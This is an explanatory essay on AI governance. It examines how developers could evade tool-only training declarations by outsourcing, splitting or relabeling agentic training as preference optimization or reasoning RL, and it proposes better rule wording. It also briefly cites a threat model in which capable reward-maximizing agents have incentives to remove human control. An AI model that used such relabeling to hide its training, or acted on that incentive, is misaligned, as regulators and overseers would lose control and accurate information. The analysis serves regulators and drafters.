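# Evading training declarations by splitting, outsourcing and relabeling agentic training stages

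## How can a true training declaration leave out agent training?

A tool-only rule is a proposed kind of AI regulation. It would let developers build AI systems that help a person with a task, but would forbid or heavily restrict agents, which pursue goals on their own across many kinds of work. For example, a chatbot that explains a tax form is a tool, while an agent might be told to sort out someone's taxes and then log into the accounts, fill in the forms and work for hours until it has filed them.

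The same language model can underlie both a tool and an agent, so the product doesn't reliably show which one the developer built. An authority checking compliance with a tool-only rule would want to know how the developer trained the model. It can ask for a training declaration, which is the developer's statement of how it trained a model or how it will. The authority uses the declaration to decide whether to certify the model as a tool. But a developer can file a declaration in which every line is true and still leave out the training that made the model an agent.

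### Who proposes tool-only rules

The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives one of the fuller accounts of the idea in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his long essay Keep The Future Human. He sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and capability. He worries least about systems with only one of these properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomy), a small language model (generality) or the Go-playing program AlphaGo (capability). Systems with two are more useful and riskier, and he would allow them under careful management but forbid systems with all three.

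Aguirre counts even a highly capable, fully general model as a tool if it only answers questions. Such a model is an awkward case because it lacks only autonomy, which a developer can add with more training.

In *How to not build AGI*, another chapter of Keep The Future Human, Aguirre proposes writing the scheme into law. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault, and in some cases personal criminal liability. Developers of weak, narrow or "passive" systems could claim a safe harbour from this liability. A company with a general and capable model would therefore have a large financial stake in whether the model counts as "passive".

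*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an engineering route to much the same end: building a "Scientist AI" that would explain data and attach probabilities to its explanations without pursuing goals in the world. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It would ban any training run above 1e24 (10 to the power 24) FLOP, or floating-point operations, the usual measure of training computation. Between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP, authorities would have to approve and monitor each run, and inspectors would check that the developer used only approved methods, for instance those on a whitelist. A tool-only rule would fit most naturally into that whitelist. It would also face a problem that *The Closing Window* (Barnett,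 2026) describes. Once a regime allows some training, its monitors must be able to confirm that only the approved work is running.

Sympathy for the general idea extends well beyond researchers. Trade unions, religious groups and AI safety organizations have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration, as reproduced in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, favours "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" and calls for review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that is not obviously controllable.

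### Why they single out agent training

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) considers a very capable system whose objective is to maximize its reward, when people may at some point withhold that reward. Such a system would collect more reward if nobody could interfere, so it has a strong incentive to remove human control. The paper extends this concern beyond reinforcement learning to any agent that plans over long periods. It proposes that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this sort, and should tightly control the resources for building them.

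Cohen and colleagues think testing a finished model is unlikely to reveal its dangerous tendencies. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), argues that to learn whether a system would escape human control, the tester may have to give it an opportunity to do so. This argument concerns systems more capable than their testers can handle, and it is less convincing for weaker ones. Training declarations are important because of this limit on testing. If a test could show whether a model was dangerous, an authority would have much less reason to care how it was trained.

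Bengio and colleagues trace dangerous agency to two sources, reward maximization and the imitation of people. A model trained only to continue human text may have absorbed human goals, including the wish to survive. If they are right, a ban on agentic reinforcement learning (rewarding a model on tasks in which it takes several actions in an environment and sees their results) would block the most direct way to create an agent but leave other ways open.

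Some writers would regulate agents instead of training. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring a system's agency and setting an enforceable limit on it, modeled on emission standards. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). His proposal presupposes that companies will build such agents.

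### The law in December 2026

No law in force appears to require a developer to declare that a model is a tool and not an agent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a paper from July, identifies only one dedicated governance framework for agentic AI, Singapore's, which dates from January and is guidance, not statute. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. An approval process like that would presumably need some account of each model's training, but the bill is still a proposal, and it defines superintelligence by what a system can do, not by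 how it was trained.

There are therefore no tool-only declarations to study. Evidence about how they would fail has to come from laws that use computation thresholds, draft agreements like the one by Scher and colleagues, and older fields such as tax and arms control, where people have long filed documents that are true but incomplete.

### What a developer would declare at each stage

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. A declaration of this stage would give the model's size, the sources and quantity of data, the amount of computation, the dates and the data centres.

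Supervised fine-tuning comes next, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to prompts. Developers call this instruction tuning when the training pairs are instructions and responses. The developer would list the datasets and say who, or what, wrote them. Authorship matters because the examples may be records of another model working as an agent, and a model can learn to act as an agent by copying such records, without any reinforcement learning.

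Reinforcement learning takes several forms. Preference optimization trains the model to favour outputs that people or another model judged better (some versions are not strictly reinforcement learning, but they serve the same purpose). Reasoning reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers to problems a computer can check, such as mathematics. Agentic reinforcement learning puts the model in an environment, a software setting with its own tasks and scoring, such as a simulated office computer or a code repository. An authority would want to know, for each form, where the reward came from, what the tasks were, how many rollouts (complete attempts at a task) the model generated, how many actions each rollout contained and how much computation the training took in total.

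At release, the developer publishes the weights or sells access to the model, but training often continues afterward. The declaration would identify the exact version, state who can change its weights after release, and describe any further training the developer has planned.

Early work on verification concentrated on pretraining. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote mainly about large pretraining runs, partly because the size of a run can be a proxy for risk and partly because policy, including the European Union's AI Act, already emphasized size. They added that international agreements might one day have to address post-training, which is everything after pretraining. A tool-only rule has to start with post-training because developers do their agent training at that stage.

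### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the developer had to declare. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) took this distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks states' declarations of their nuclear material and facilities.

Iraq is the standard nuclear example. In the 1980s the agency's inspectors regularly checked the material that Iraq had declared, much of it reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre, and found it in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large uranium-enrichment programme that Iraq had never declared, and about which they had learned almost nothing from years of accurate checks on the declared fuel.

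Baker and colleagues base their verification scheme on this split. On the declared side, an authority has to confirm that the developer did the training it described and that this training obeyed the rules. The second check is for developers that are "honest but non-compliant", meaning that they openly declare something forbidden and hope nobody notices. On the undeclared side, the authority has to confirm that known clusters of AI chips did no hidden work and that no hidden clusters exist. If all four checks succeed, it follows logically that the developer complied. If one check is weak, the whole scheme is about as weak, because a developer that wants to cheat will exploit it.

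What an authority must check depends on the rule. If the rule requires a company to do something, such as run the model it advertises, Baker and colleagues think it is enough to check that the company's declaration is correct. A tool-only rule is a prohibition, so the authority must look for things the declaration leaves out, which is much harder.

The scheme has two limits. It covers only large-scale computing, which the paper defines as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The paper also notes that a rule about 90 percent of a frontier model's training data would be feasible to enforce, but a rule about all of it might not be, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing. A flat ban on agent training is the stricter kind of rule.

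The other limit is that Baker and colleagues account for chips, whereas enforcing a tool-only rule requires the full history of one model. Suppose a second company takes the model, trains it as an agent on its own chips, and accurately declares the work as its own project. All the chip time is accounted for, but the original developer's declaration still contains no agent training, and the model keeps its certificate unless someone connects the two declarations. The remedy is to attach declarations to a model lineage, a record of all the models, weights and training stages from which a given model descends.

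### One declaration, four explanations

A fictional case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a country adopts this rule: "A developer may release a general-purpose model as a tool if it has not trained the model by agentic reinforcement learning." A developer then files a declaration for a model trained with 3e24 FLOP in total:

- Pretraining on public and licensed text and code.
- Instruction tuning on written questions and answers.
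- Preference optimization, using people's judgements of competing answers.
- Agent training: none.

This is a realistic size for a capable model, though far from the frontier. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, at about 4e24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5e24. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a new model of this size should do better than those did. The draft treaty would prohibit the model because it is at three times the treaty's limit, while under Aguirre's scheme the developer would not have to report it, because reporting of computation starts at 1e25 FLOP.

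The authority certifies the model. Some months later it turns out to be a competent agent.

A developer may lie, running agentic reinforcement learning but writing "none" on the declaration. Rewording the rule would not help, because it already covers this training. Inspections, whistleblower protection and penalties large enough to deter lying would help.

Alternatively, the developer may have read the rule closely and planned around it. The rule covers only training that the developer has done by the day of filing. If a sister company did the agent training, or the developer did it after certification, a declaration of "none" was true when filed. It was also complete, because the rule did not require the developer to declare that training. The defect is in the rule's wording, which a legislature can widen to cover training by anyone at any time, with a duty to update the declaration. The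 legislature can also add an anti-avoidance rule, which applies the law to what an arrangement achieves, whatever its form.

A developer may leave out agent training without intending to evade the rules, because it defines the term differently from the inspector. For example, a model might search the web several times before each answer during preference optimization, after which people judge the answers. The engineers classify this as preference optimization because human preferences supply the reward, while an inspector looking at the same logs sees a model taking several actions in an environment and learning from the outcome. Both readings are reasonable. Definitions with worked examples would prevent many such disputes, and so would letting developers ask the authority for a ruling in advance. For ambiguous findings in general, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a simple request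 for clarification, and they cite the standing consultative commissions that parties to arms-control treaties have used for this purpose.

The last possibility is that the people who signed the declaration didn't know about the agent training. For example, a contractor running the preference optimization might try to fix complaints about stale answers by adding a short round of reinforcement learning in which the model uses a web browser, and note it in a log that the people preparing the declaration never open. A penalty for lying wouldn't prevent this, because everyone who signed believed the declaration was true. The rules should require the developer to keep lineage records and question its suppliers, and require the suppliers to answer.

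These four declarations are identical, including the word "none". An authority could tell them apart only with evidence from inside the companies, such as logs, contracts, messages and interviews. Nobody knows how common each would be. In a large firm with many contractors, confusion is probably more common than fraud, and a regime that relied only on heavy penalties would target the wrong problem.

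Better wording on the form would help. "Agent training: none" doesn't specify whose training it covers, up to what date, or by whose definition. A more specific declaration would read, "After asking every supplier and affiliate, the developer knows of no training, by anyone, in which the model took more than one action in an environment." The developer would then have to disclose a sister company's work if it was already done, the engineers would have to mention the web searches, and somebody would have to read the contractor's log. The declaration still wouldn't cover training that starts after it is made.

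## Where does preference optimization end and agentic reinforcement learning begin?

The fictional rule forbids agentic reinforcement learning, and the developer declared preference optimization. A training stage can be both, so the declaration doesn't establish that the developer followed the rule. "Preference optimization" refers to where the training signal comes from, while "agentic" refers to what the model was doing when it produced the outputs. A developer can use the same formula to train on a comparison of two chat answers or of two records of a model working through a forty-step task.

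### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The older way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it in three phases. The developer first fine-tunes the model on good answers. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt $x$, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer $y$ a score $r(x,y)$, on the assumption that differences in score predict people's choices:

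$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is 50 percent, and if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, it is about 88 percent.

The third phase is the reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the weights to maximize

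$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the end of the first phase. The KL term measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has drifted from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could learn to write strange answers that the reward model overrates.

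An output in this procedure can span several messages. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), people compare entire conversations, and the algorithm accounts for the long-term consequences of each message.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without the separate reward model and the third phase. For any given reward, the objective above has an exact best solution. Turned around, that solution expresses the reward in terms of the model:

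$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\ell(y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the log-ratio, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It measures how much more or less likely training has made the answer.

The awkward quantity $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share it, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that the developer can minimize directly on a fixed set of pairs:

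$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]\big)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2 (about 7.4 times as likely as in the frozen copy) and the rejected answer has −1 (about 0.37 times as likely). The input to $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, the loss is $-\ln 0.574$, or about 0.55. The loss was 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero, so the model has learned something about the preference.

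Researchers disagree on whether DPO is reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues, who invented it, call it "RL-free" because training involves no loop of generating and scoring, although it pursues the same objective as RLHF. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, call it "a widely used offline RL method". *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts DPO and PPO in one framework. A developer who ran DPO and declared "no reinforcement learning" would be right by the inventors' usage but wrong by other researchers'. A legislature can avoid the dispute by writing "training on rewards or preferences".

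### Group-relative policy optimization

For problems with checkable answers, a developer can replace people's judgements with a program. *DeepSeekMath* introduced the algorithm that many developers use for this, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem, and the program compares each final answer with the known one. In the simple version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, a match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of its group:

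$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that PPO normally needs another network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO saves memory by using the group's average instead.

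Training then works on individual tokens, which are words or word fragments. In the form given by *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), each token in attempt $i$ contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

and training maximizes the average of these contributions, taken first within each attempt and then across the group. Here $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. Tokens in good attempts become more likely and tokens in bad ones less so. The clip removes any incentive to move a probability too far in one update. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* is about mathematics problems on which the model can also run code. The objective is the ordinary one, and the attempts simply contain some code and its results.

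### One-step and many-step problems

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, draws the line formally. It defines two kinds of training, each as a version of the Markov decision process, the standard description of a decision problem as a set of states, actions and rewards.

They define conventional training as a one-step problem:

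$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R},\ T=1,\ \gamma=1\rangle, \qquad \text{maximize } \mathbb{E}\big[r(a)\big]$$

The prompt is the only starting state in $\mathcal{S}$. The action $a$ is the complete answer, after which the transition rule $\mathcal{P}$ ends the episode. The reward $\mathcal{R}$ is one number. The number of steps, $T$, is 1, so the discount on later rewards, $\gamma$, has no effect.

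Agentic reinforcement learning is a many-step problem in which the model sees only part of the situation:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma, \mathcal{O}\rangle, \qquad \text{maximize } \mathbb{E}\big[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\big]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is now below 1. At each step, the model receives an observation $o_t = \mathcal{O}(s_t)$ of the world's state $s_t$ and responds with text or with an action such as a search. The world then moves to a new state that depends on what the model did. For example, a coding agent observes only the files it has opened, and its edits change the results of the next test run. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and makes explicit that each action depends on the whole history of earlier observations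 and actions.

These definitions classify training by its structure, and the usual labels don't match them. Zhang and colleagues call one-step training "preference-based", but they include training rewarded by a program that checks answers, so ordinary reasoning training falls into this category. They discuss reasoning with tools under agentic reinforcement learning, although the same sort of program may supply the reward. They also list DPO on successful and failed transcripts among the ways to train an agent to plan.

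Anyone drafting a law with these definitions would have to define a step. The GRPO formula treats every token as a step, so a chatbot takes several hundred steps whenever it writes a paragraph. Under the one-step definition, the entire answer is a single step. The useful unit for a rule is the turn, meaning everything the model writes until something outside it responds.

### Preference optimization on agent transcripts

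In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained agents with DPO in three simulated settings: a shopping website, a laboratory for elementary science experiments, and a household. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, on transcripts of expert behaviour. The model then attempted each training task. When the environment gave the model's transcript and the expert's different scores, the higher-scoring transcript became the preferred output and the other became the rejected one. They trained the model on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss and, in two of the three settings, ran the whole cycle twice.

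To apply the loss they needed the probability of a whole transcript $e$ for an instruction $u$. They multiplied the probabilities of the model's actions $a_j$, each given the actions and observations before it:

$$\pi_\theta(e|u) = \prod_{j=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \dots, o_{j-1})$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so a transcript's log-ratio is the sum of its actions' log-ratios. The earlier example therefore works unchanged for a transcript of 40 steps. A log-ratio of +2 might consist of 40 contributions averaging 0.05, which makes each action in the preferred transcript about 5 percent more likely than before, on average. In a rejected transcript of the same length, a log-ratio of −1 averages −0.025 per action. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value that Song and colleagues used for shopping and science, the loss is again 0.55. Even if a developer accurately reported the method,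 $\beta$ and the loss, an authority couldn't tell from them whether the model had written one answer or operated a laboratory.

The resulting agents were better than those trained by imitation alone. On variations of science tasks that were not in the training data, the original model scored 3.1 out of 100 and the imitation-trained one 53.0. DPO raised this to 65.0, while PPO, which everyone agrees is reinforcement learning, lowered it to 51.7. The expert transcripts for these tasks averaged 14.4 turns, so the result shows that a preference method can train a multi-step agent. It doesn't show that DPO is generally better than PPO, because the model was small and is now old, and the paper attributes PPO's low score to instability.

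Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that $Z$ cancels only because both outputs start from the same state. Over many turns, two transcripts usually diverge after the first action, and each later state has its own $Z$, so the terms no longer cancel. They derived a loss that corrects for length and gives early steps more weight. It scored 72.4 on familiar science tasks, against 68.5 for Song and colleagues' method, but only 61.7 against 61.1 on unfamiliar ones. They also found that plain DPO did worse as the rejected transcripts grew longer. For a regulator, the cancellation problem matters little, since a method can train an agent even if its mathematical derivation is not exact.

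The preferences need not come from people, either. In *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used software tests, preferring a transcript whose final code passed to one whose code failed. They evaluated a 30-billion-parameter coding model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, allowing it up to 200 interactions with the computer per problem. It solved 37.7 percent before their training, 43.8 percent after imitation, and 49.8 percent after their version of DPO. In *FinTrace* (2026), the model made its tool calls on a live financial data server, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each transcript with a reference.

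Developers have ordinary reasons to work this way. When Zhou and colleagues tried GRPO on a web-research agent, 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead trained their 8-billion-parameter agent on 33,000 transcripts by imitation and then on 21,000 pairs by DPO, with another model scoring the transcripts. This agent scored 26.6 on a set of hard Chinese-language research questions, slightly above the 25.5 of a 32-billion-parameter agent trained with online reinforcement learning.

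That comparison somewhat overstates DPO's contribution. Most of the agent's skill came from imitation, which used neither rewards nor preferences and had already brought it to 24.2. DPO added only 2.4 points. Zhou and colleagues also list a different 30-billion-parameter agent that went from 28.3 to 44.1 when its developers added reinforcement learning. So a rule against training labeled "reinforcement learning" might well hold back the strongest research agents, but it would still let developers train competent ones.

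Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, removed the environment from this part of the training. At each step of recorded expert transcripts, the model generated four possible next actions, and they discarded any that matched the expert's. From the rest, they used the action to which the model assigned the highest probability as the rejected output, paired with the expert's action as the preferred one. They never executed the model's actions. On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 21.7 percent of the time after imitation and 41.4 percent after this training. GRPO, with full attempts in the live environment, reached 40.0 percent.

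### Reasoning training with searches and code

Reasoning training has also become more like agent training. Researchers call the overlap tool-integrated reasoning. While working on a problem, the model can stop to run a program or search for something, read the result, and continue. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* that tool-integrated reasoning "uses the same objective" as ordinary reasoning training. In their notation, reasoning without tools is the special case in which the model may not run code.

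The researchers started with two Qwen3 reasoning models that rarely used a Python tool when offered one. The smaller averaged 0.07 calls per attempt, and the larger made almost none. The researchers first trained the models to imitate transcripts from gpt-oss-120B, then used reinforcement learning on very hard mathematics problems. The reward depended only on the final answer, not on tool use, but the problems were hard enough that running code helped. The sandbox kept its variables between calls, so the models could build on earlier results.

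On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 82.5 percent without tools to 96.7 percent with them, and the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 88.8 to 99.2. When Cheng and colleagues removed the tool, the trained models scored 79.2 and 89.2, about where they had started. The gain on this test therefore came almost entirely from calling the tool and reading the results. The models could make up to 128 tool calls per problem during evaluation. An engineer could fairly label the training "reasoning, mathematics, reward from checked answers", but it is agentic reinforcement learning by Zhang and colleagues' many-step definition.

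Other projects give the model a search engine. *Search-R1* (2025) trains a model to write its own queries and reason about the results as they arrive. *E3-TIR* (2026) offers both Wikipedia searches and a code interpreter, and bases the reward mainly on whether the final answer is right. AutoTIR, a 2025 system described in *Guided by Trajectories* (2026), lets the model decide whether to use a tool and which one. A stage called "pretraining" can also involve search. *MaskSearch* (2025) uses the term for a task in which a model learns, by imitation or reinforcement learning, to search for the information it needs to fill in hidden words.

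None of this is exotic. Zhang and colleagues call tool-integrated reasoning "a baseline feature of advanced agentic models" and give OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 as examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains how a reward for the answer alone is enough: using the tool makes a correct answer more likely, so the model learns when to use it. (Whether reasoning training without any tools also improves agent work is a separate question.)

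### What a rule could name instead

The table sets the usual labels beside features that an inspector could look for in training records.

| Usual label | What the developer trains on | Turns per attempt | Tools | Feedback from the environment | Source of reward or preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | Pairs of single answers | One | None | None | People or a model |
| RLHF | Pairs of whole conversations | Several | None needed | The other party's replies | People |
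| DPO | Agent transcripts (Song and colleagues) | About 5 to 14 on average in expert transcripts | Simulated shop, laboratory, household | Yes, while the model made the transcripts | Score from the environment |
| DPO | Coding transcripts (Yu and colleagues) | Many | Commands in a software project | Yes, while the model made the transcripts | Software tests |
| DPO | Single actions within expert transcripts (Chen and Yuille) | One new action at each recorded step | The model writes tool calls, but nothing runs them | Only what the recordings contain | The expert's action |
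| Reasoning reinforcement learning | Text-only solutions | One | None | None | Answer checker |
| Reasoning reinforcement learning | Solutions with code (Cheng and colleagues) | Many; up to 128 tool calls in evaluation | Python | Yes | Answer checker |
| Agentic reinforcement learning | Attempts at tasks in an environment | Many | Yes | Yes | Success at the task, sometimes progress toward it |

The source of reward is the least useful column for distinguishing agentic training from other training, because people, models and answer checkers can all supply the reward whether or not the model uses tools. It is still worth declaring, because it shows what the developer trained the model to aim for.

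A definition based on both turns and feedback works much better. A rule could cover "any training that uses attempts in which a model acted through software, received the result, and then chose a further action, whether the developer imitated, compared or rewarded those attempts". This wording applies regardless of the algorithm. It also covers how the data was made, which is essential for DPO because the DPO stage itself may run on stored files without an environment. The rule counts turns, not tool calls, so a model that sends ten searches at once and then answers from the results has received feedback once. To exclude this case, drafters can specify that writing the final answer isn't a further action.

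The records should usually show this feature. Song and colleagues left the environment's outputs out of the loss so that the model learned only from its own actions, and *Search-R1* and *MaskSearch* do the same with retrieved text. Training code that separates the model's own text from text returned by a tool is a good sign that the data contain interaction, whatever the developer called the stage.

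Tools are more useful for writing exemptions. Zhang and colleagues distinguish actions that gather information from actions that change the environment, and a legislature might treat a read-only search of an encyclopedia more leniently than access to someone's email. Code execution fits this division badly because a Python session that stores variables changes its environment, and Python can do nearly anything its sandbox permits. An exemption for code would have to specify whether the sandbox has a network connection, what files it contains, and whether anything in it lasts after the attempt.

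Some cases would remain unclear even if everyone were honest. The mathematics model with a Python tool satisfies the proposed wording, but it only answers its user's questions, and Aguirre would count such a system as a tool. Applied strictly, the wording would cover many of the reasoning models now on sale. A legislature could allow a limited number of turns in a sealed sandbox, but any limit would be arbitrary. It could also require developers to declare such training without forbidding it, which would leave open whether the method should trigger the law at all.

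Conversation is another hard case. A tutoring model trained on comparisons of entire lessons sends a message, receives the pupil's reply, and bases its next message on that reply. Mathematically, the pupil is an environment. Most people wouldn't call the tutor an agent just because of that, and the words "acted through software" are meant to exclude it. But they would also exclude a model trained over many turns to persuade people, which a legislature may care about more than a model that can search an encyclopedia.

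Chen and Yuille's method is the hardest to place. The model never acts during training, but it learns from records of an expert acting. The proposed wording covers the method only if the expert was a model, a restriction that is hard to justify. Changing "a model" to "a model or a person" would fix that, but every large pretraining dataset would then count, because public text contains many records of people typing commands and reading the output. The best repair is probably to limit the rule to records that the developer generated, bought or selected to teach a model to act. The test would then depend partly on the developer's purpose, which is harder to determine from a log than the number of turns.

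## Does reasoning training produce agents anyway?

Suppose a developer follows even the wider wording and never trains on records of a model acting through software. It trains its model to solve written mathematics problems and to write answers people prefer, and it declares exactly that. If the model still became a capable agent, the declaration would be correct and complete, and the flaw would be in the rule.

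On present evidence, this developer would probably get a poor agent. But a small amount of further training might make it a decent one, and stages called "reasoning" or "pretraining" now often contain some agent data.

An agent's performance depends on its base model (the weights after pretraining), its post-training and its scaffold. The scaffold is the software that carries out the model's tool calls, returns the results and repeats this until the task is finished. It doesn't change the weights, so a training declaration would leave it out. The most useful experiments vary one of these three factors and hold the other two fixed, but few exist.

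### Training on mathematics, testing on agent tasks

In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no post-training. The first copy trained only on mathematics problems, in 100 updates of 64 problems with eight attempts at each. The other two trained on the same mathematics plus three puzzle games, Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper. For one of these, the game reward depended on the final result, while for the other a solver program scored every move. They then tested all the models, without further training, in a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop).

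| Reinforcement learning | Household tasks completed (%) | Shopping, partial credit (%) | Shopping, fully correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Mathematics | 11.6 | 21.8 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics and games, reward for the result | 11.0 | 32.8 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics and games, reward for each move | 16.1 | 42.0 | 1.3 |

After training on mathematics alone, the model completed about one in nine household tasks, up from almost none, and chose products closer to what the shopper wanted. But it almost never bought exactly the right product, and neither did the models that had also trained on games, which involve many steps with feedback.

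Some of the household gain may come from learning to reply in the expected form rather than from better planning. The untrained model scored 7 percent on GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test where guessing would get 25 percent, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. Mathematics training raised the score to 35 percent, probably in part by teaching the model to reply in the expected form, which any agent needs to do. The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model and one training run per recipe, and a larger model might transfer more of what it learns to other tasks.

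Even agent training doesn't always carry over to other agent tasks. Yuan and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Its success rate rose from 26.1 to 34.8 percent on new airline tasks but fell from 20.2 to 13.5 percent on telecommunications tasks, which it had not trained on. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that such differences depend partly on the training environment. Training carries over better when the environment gives the model more information and requires more planning, and even adding irrelevant details to what the model observes helps. A declaration that gives only the subject of the training tasks therefore reveals little about the range of agent tasks the model can do.

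Results look better when the model can use a tool during mathematics training. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a Python tool for 510 steps and report strong generalization to other tool-use tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) found that tool use learned on mathematics transfers to other reasoning problems. But training with a tool already counts as agentic under the many-step definition, and Shang and colleagues call it agentic themselves, so these results don't show that reasoning training produces agents.

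There is also some evidence that agent training teaches models to do things the base model can't do at all. Researchers can test this by giving each model many attempts at a problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. In mathematics without tools, earlier studies found that base models catch up with trained ones as the attempts increase, which suggests that training mainly makes a model more reliable. For tool use, however, Zhai and Shao (2026) found in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that the trained agent's lead grew with more attempts.

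### From one-turn bug fixing to an agent

The experiment that should most worry a drafter is *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to fix software bugs inside a fixed workflow. A program prompts the model to identify the file containing the bug and then to write an edit, so the model never chooses the next step. The reinforcement learning covered only the edit, with a reward of 1 if the edited code passed the project's tests. Each attempt was a single turn, so a developer could fairly declare this training as reasoning reinforcement learning.

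The researchers then trained the model to imitate 5,016 transcripts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as a software agent. They used no agentic reinforcement learning. In a scaffold that allowed up to 100 turns, the model solved 48.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified, close to the 49.0 percent solved by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fictional rule would permit all of this, but the wider wording would not.

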